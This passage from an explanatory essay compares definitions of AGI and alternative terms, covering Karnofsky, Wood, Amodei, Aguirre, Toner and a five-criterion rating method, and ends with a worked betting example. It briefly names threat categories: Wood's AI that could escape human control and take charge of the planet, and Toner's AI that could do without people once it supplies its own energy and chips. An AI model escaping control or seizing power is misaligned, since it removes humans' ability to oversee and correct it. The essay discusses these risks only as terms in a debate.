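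Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which he called "still far from precise" in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views*, another copy of the post. AI could qualify by being able to do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, for about what people would cost. Unlike OpenAI's Charter, this test specifies a year and makes clear that meeting either the jobs or the wages threshold is enough. But the test is only one part of the definition, and we have no agreed way to measure whether some other change is as large as the industrial revolution.

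Other writers soon used "transformative AI" for smaller changes. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some meant a change like the one electricity brought. One definition in LawAI's collection covers any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so an ordinary chatbot could qualify. Another requires software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. If growth is normally 3% a year, it would have to reach 30%, and the economy would double in under three years instead of about 23. Open Philanthropy later published a note to explain how extreme a change it meant.

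A definition based on effects is also hard to apply in advance. A government might ban a system that would otherwise have transformed the economy, or companies might take decades to learn how to use it. "Transformative AI" is therefore a good term for a funder deciding what to prepare for, but a poor one for deciding whether a new model has crossed a threshold.

The futurist David Wood proposed three terms that concern what a system *could* do. Wood (2023), in *Better concepts for a better debate about the future of AI*, wanted people to set "AGI" aside and ask about these instead:

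- **Potentially catastrophic AI** is powerful enough to play a central role in the rapid deaths of, say, 100 million people.
- **Science, engineering and medicine transforming AI** could produce results such as cheap treatments for cancer and ageing, abundant clean energy, or the revival of people preserved at low temperatures.
- **Potentially humanity-usurping AI** could escape human control and take charge of the planet.

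These terms let a transhumanist say which parts of the future they want and which they fear. Wood hopes for the medical advances without a fully general or autonomous machine, which is hard to express if "superintelligence" stands for both the cure and the danger. He also thinks his terms avoid the question of whether a machine truly understands anything. However, the terms don't provide a way to measure danger before a disaster, and one system might fit all three. A program that could design a cure for cancer might also be able to design a lethal virus.

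### Terms for what AI can do

Other replacement terms still focus on ability but are meant to specify which abilities matter. Goertzel prefers "human-capable AGI" to "human-level AI". It means AGI that at least matches human ability in every major aspect of intelligence, but it doesn't specify which people to compare the machine with or which aspects count as major.

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, narrows the list of abilities. He uses "STEM-capable" for AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do. He worries about what such a machine could invent, so it doesn't matter to him whether it can also write novels or comfort a patient. But "basic mental machinery" also covers a machine that could do physics but hasn't yet learned any. We would have to guess what it could learn, because a test of its present knowledge might not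 tell us.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", which he called imprecise and burdened with science fiction and hype. He described a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker does, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

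This description is much more informative than "AGI", since it separates skill, independence, speed and number. A critic can accept the claim about skill but doubt that there will be enough chips to run millions of copies. But the term "powerful AI" conveys this description only to readers who know the essay, and many people would apply the term to the chatbot on their phone.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped to found the Future of Life Institute, prefers a series of grades. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, also rejects the idea of a single "human level". His main grades for general-purpose AI are:

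| Grade | What the system can do | Related term |
|---|---|---|
| Human-competitive | Performs tasks at the average human level, and sometimes above it | Weak AGI |
| Expert-competitive | Performs most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy | Partial AGI |
| Superhuman | Performs roughly all intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level | Full AGI |
| Highly superhuman | Far surpasses even the combined expertise of humanity | Superintelligence |

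With these grades, someone who says that weak AGI already exists and someone who says that full AGI doesn't can see that they agree. Aguirre admits that his grades are points on a continuous scale, so there will still be borderline cases. His "full AGI" is also far more capable than any one person. He compares it to the ten most competent people you know combined, and Google DeepMind would probably call such a system artificial superintelligence.

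Aguirre also reinterprets the letters of "AGI" as autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks the greatest danger comes from combining all three at a high level, which so far only humans do. An excellent medical program that can't act alone has intelligence without the other two, and a very capable chatbot that needs constant supervision lacks only autonomy. Limiting any one of the three could make a system safer, so regulators would have an option besides banning intelligent machines, but they would still need a way to measure autonomy.

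### Should people stop saying "AGI"?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in 2026 that "AGI" had become almost useless because AI had improved so much. She calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, a vague term was good enough. Now some systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so one person may use "AGI" to mean systems that already exist and another to mean something much more capable.

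Toner's argument depends on AI having very uneven abilities. If machines had advanced steadily from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, they might have met most definitions of AGI at about the same time, and the differences between them would hardly have mattered. She thinks the term began to fail as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not at human level in most ways.

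She recommends that people who expect AI to change everything at some point should name that point and explain why it matters. Her suggestions include:

- AI that does all AI research, which could start an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without them
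- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration

These are much better starting points for an argument than "AGI", because it is clear why each one matters. But some are no easier to recognise. Investigators could check whether a group of machines kept its own power stations and chip factories running, but there is no agreed test for whether a machine is conscious.

Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful for AI far beyond today's, because she thinks we are not yet close enough to such AI for the term's vagueness to cause confusion. One reader replied that misleading definitions of it were already appearing. Since then, Trump's order has applied "Super Intelligence" to all AI, and Microsoft has used the word for systems that might excel only in medicine, which supports the reader's point. People can make a term confusing by stretching it, even if the technology is still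 a long way off.

Altman and LeCun dislike "AGI" for different reasons. In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that it was "not a super useful term", because people define it differently and because work, on which some definitions are based, keeps changing. As Aguilera Briones points out, OpenAI has continued to raise money on the promise of building AGI. An agreed definition would answer Altman's first complaint but wouldn't satisfy LeCun, who thinks "general" is a false description of human intelligence. He named the company he founded after leaving Meta "Advanced Machine Intelligence", which avoids the word "general" but doesn't specify how advanced the machine must be.

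The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a better definition would achieve much. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that nothing in particular happens when a system crosses the threshold, however we define it, so a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act. That claim was too strong in 2025, when a declaration could still have triggered a clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. It has become more accurate since the companies removed that clause.

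The best reason to keep the term "AGI" is that AI companies use it for their goal. LawAI's review points out that the public can use the same word to hold them to account and to ask whether it wants them to reach that goal. This is worthwhile even for someone who thinks the companies will fail. Replacing "AGI" with a neutral term such as "highly capable foundation model" might make the question sound technical. Governments also have environmental policies without an exact definition of "the environment". But Maas warns that talking about AGI as a future event can make it seem inevitable, so people discuss how to cope with it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it.

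*AGI is Here*, an online debate, includes two more arguments for keeping the term "AGI". One participant observes that even a crisp definition becomes vague when applied to something complicated. That is true, but some definitions leave far fewer doubtful cases than others. The other argument is that "AGI" still marks a contrast with narrow AI. That contrast has become less helpful, because most of the systems people now argue about are on the same side of it.

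### A way to judge definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones proposed a method for judging definitions of AGI, called DAF-AGI. It is meant for cases where somebody needs a public verdict on whether a system qualifies. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. **Test:** Can competent people use the definition to decide whether a system passes or fails?
2. **Breadth:** Does it require ability in many different fields, chosen in advance, or success with unfamiliar problems?
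3. **Autonomy:** Does it state whether the system has to act on its own? Either answer is acceptable, but silence is not.
4. **Comparison:** Does it specify which people or what other standard the system must match?
5. **Stability:** If someone revises the test, can we still interpret the old results?

Aguilera Briones gave these ratings:

| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
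|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences. Chollet's definition, for example, gets only "partial" for stability because the second version of ARC-AGI was much harder than the first, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

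The method also includes an audit of the people and institutions behind a definition. The audit records who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who decides whether a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the definition. These facts don't affect the ratings, since a company can profit from a sound definition, but they matter to a government that adopts the definition. For example, a country could build its own data centres and still regulate AI by thresholds that a foreign company wrote and can change.

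Aguilera Briones tried the method on a typical claim that AGI is here because AI systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold only under the performance definition in the first row, and only if everyone accepted the choice of tasks. DeepMind's levels put the systems at "Emerging", and the definitions of Hendrycks and colleagues and of Chollet did not support the claim. There wasn't enough evidence about work to decide whether the claim held under the Charter's kind of definition.

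The claim sounds stronger than it is because "a well-educated adult" can refer to two very different standards. A system might beat such an adult on 80 of 100 tasks but remember nothing from the day before. It would pass if we counted tasks, but fail if it had to match the adult in every major mental ability, including memory.

The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. After GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the answer under Chollet's definition might be different. If a future system met every definition, the choice of definition would no longer matter.

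Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same ratings. The lowest-rated definition is a composite of common phrases, and no particular person proposed it. Its ratings show that this loose wording makes a poor public standard, but a serious defender of performance tests could probably write a better definition.

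The criteria also suit only one purpose. Aguilera Briones accepts that people who just want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness, and that someone who wants early warning of danger should accept some false alarms. A definition with low ratings could therefore still have been good enough to bring researchers together for a conference.

### Turning "AGI by 2030" into a bet

Suppose a transhumanist says that we will have AGI by 2030 and a researcher disagrees. They decide to bet on it, so they need a statement that a referee could judge. They might start from a strict test that Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes, under which an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. That still leaves "almost any" and "prefer" open. After some negotiation, they agree on this:

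> Before 1 January 2031, one AI system will do a month's work in each of 50 occupations that people do entirely on computers. In at least 45 of them, judges who don't know who did the work will rate it at least as highly as the work of the median of five experienced workers.

They also need some conditions:

- The referee draws the occupations at random from an official list of jobs in 2026, and keeps them secret until the trial begins, so that nobody can train a system specially for them.
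- The system gets the same instructions, tools and training materials as a new employee.
- Nobody changes it between jobs except to give it those materials.
- It costs no more to run than a worker's wages.
- If nobody has held a trial by the deadline, the referee cancels the bet.

Even the date needed attention, because "by 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

If the transhumanist thinks the statement has a 70% chance of being true and the researcher thinks 20%, each can stake $100 and expect to profit. By their own estimates, the transhumanist gains $40 on average and the researcher $60. But if both say 50%, they don't disagree about this event, and their argument about "AGI by 2030" was at least partly about what "AGI" means.

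The statement is far from perfect, because a system that matched people in 88% of all such occupations would have about a 44% chance of passing, depending on which 50 the referee drew. The exact threshold makes it clear who wins, but it doesn't make the difference between passing and failing any more important.

The trial also leaves out much of what the two people originally cared about. The researcher may have thought of AGI as the ability to solve kinds of problems that nobody has met before, but most of the 50 jobs will consist of familiar problems. Nursing, plumbing and other physical work don't count. The transhumanist was probably most interested in what would happen next, such as an intelligence explosion or a cure for ageing. A system could pass the trial without leading to either. A system good enough at AI research to start an intelligence explosion could also fail because it was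 bad at bookkeeping and customer service.

They could recover some of this by making separate bets, for example one on whether AI will do all the research at a leading AI company and another on whether an AI-designed drug will extend people's lives in a large trial. The transhumanist might win one and lose the other, which a single bet on "AGI" would have hidden.

Other parts of the original idea are harder to recover. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a forum post that flatly rejects such predictions, associates AGI with the androids and sentient supercomputers of science fiction. If the researcher also expects AGI to be sentient, the two of them can't include sentience in the bet until they agree on what evidence would persuade the referee.
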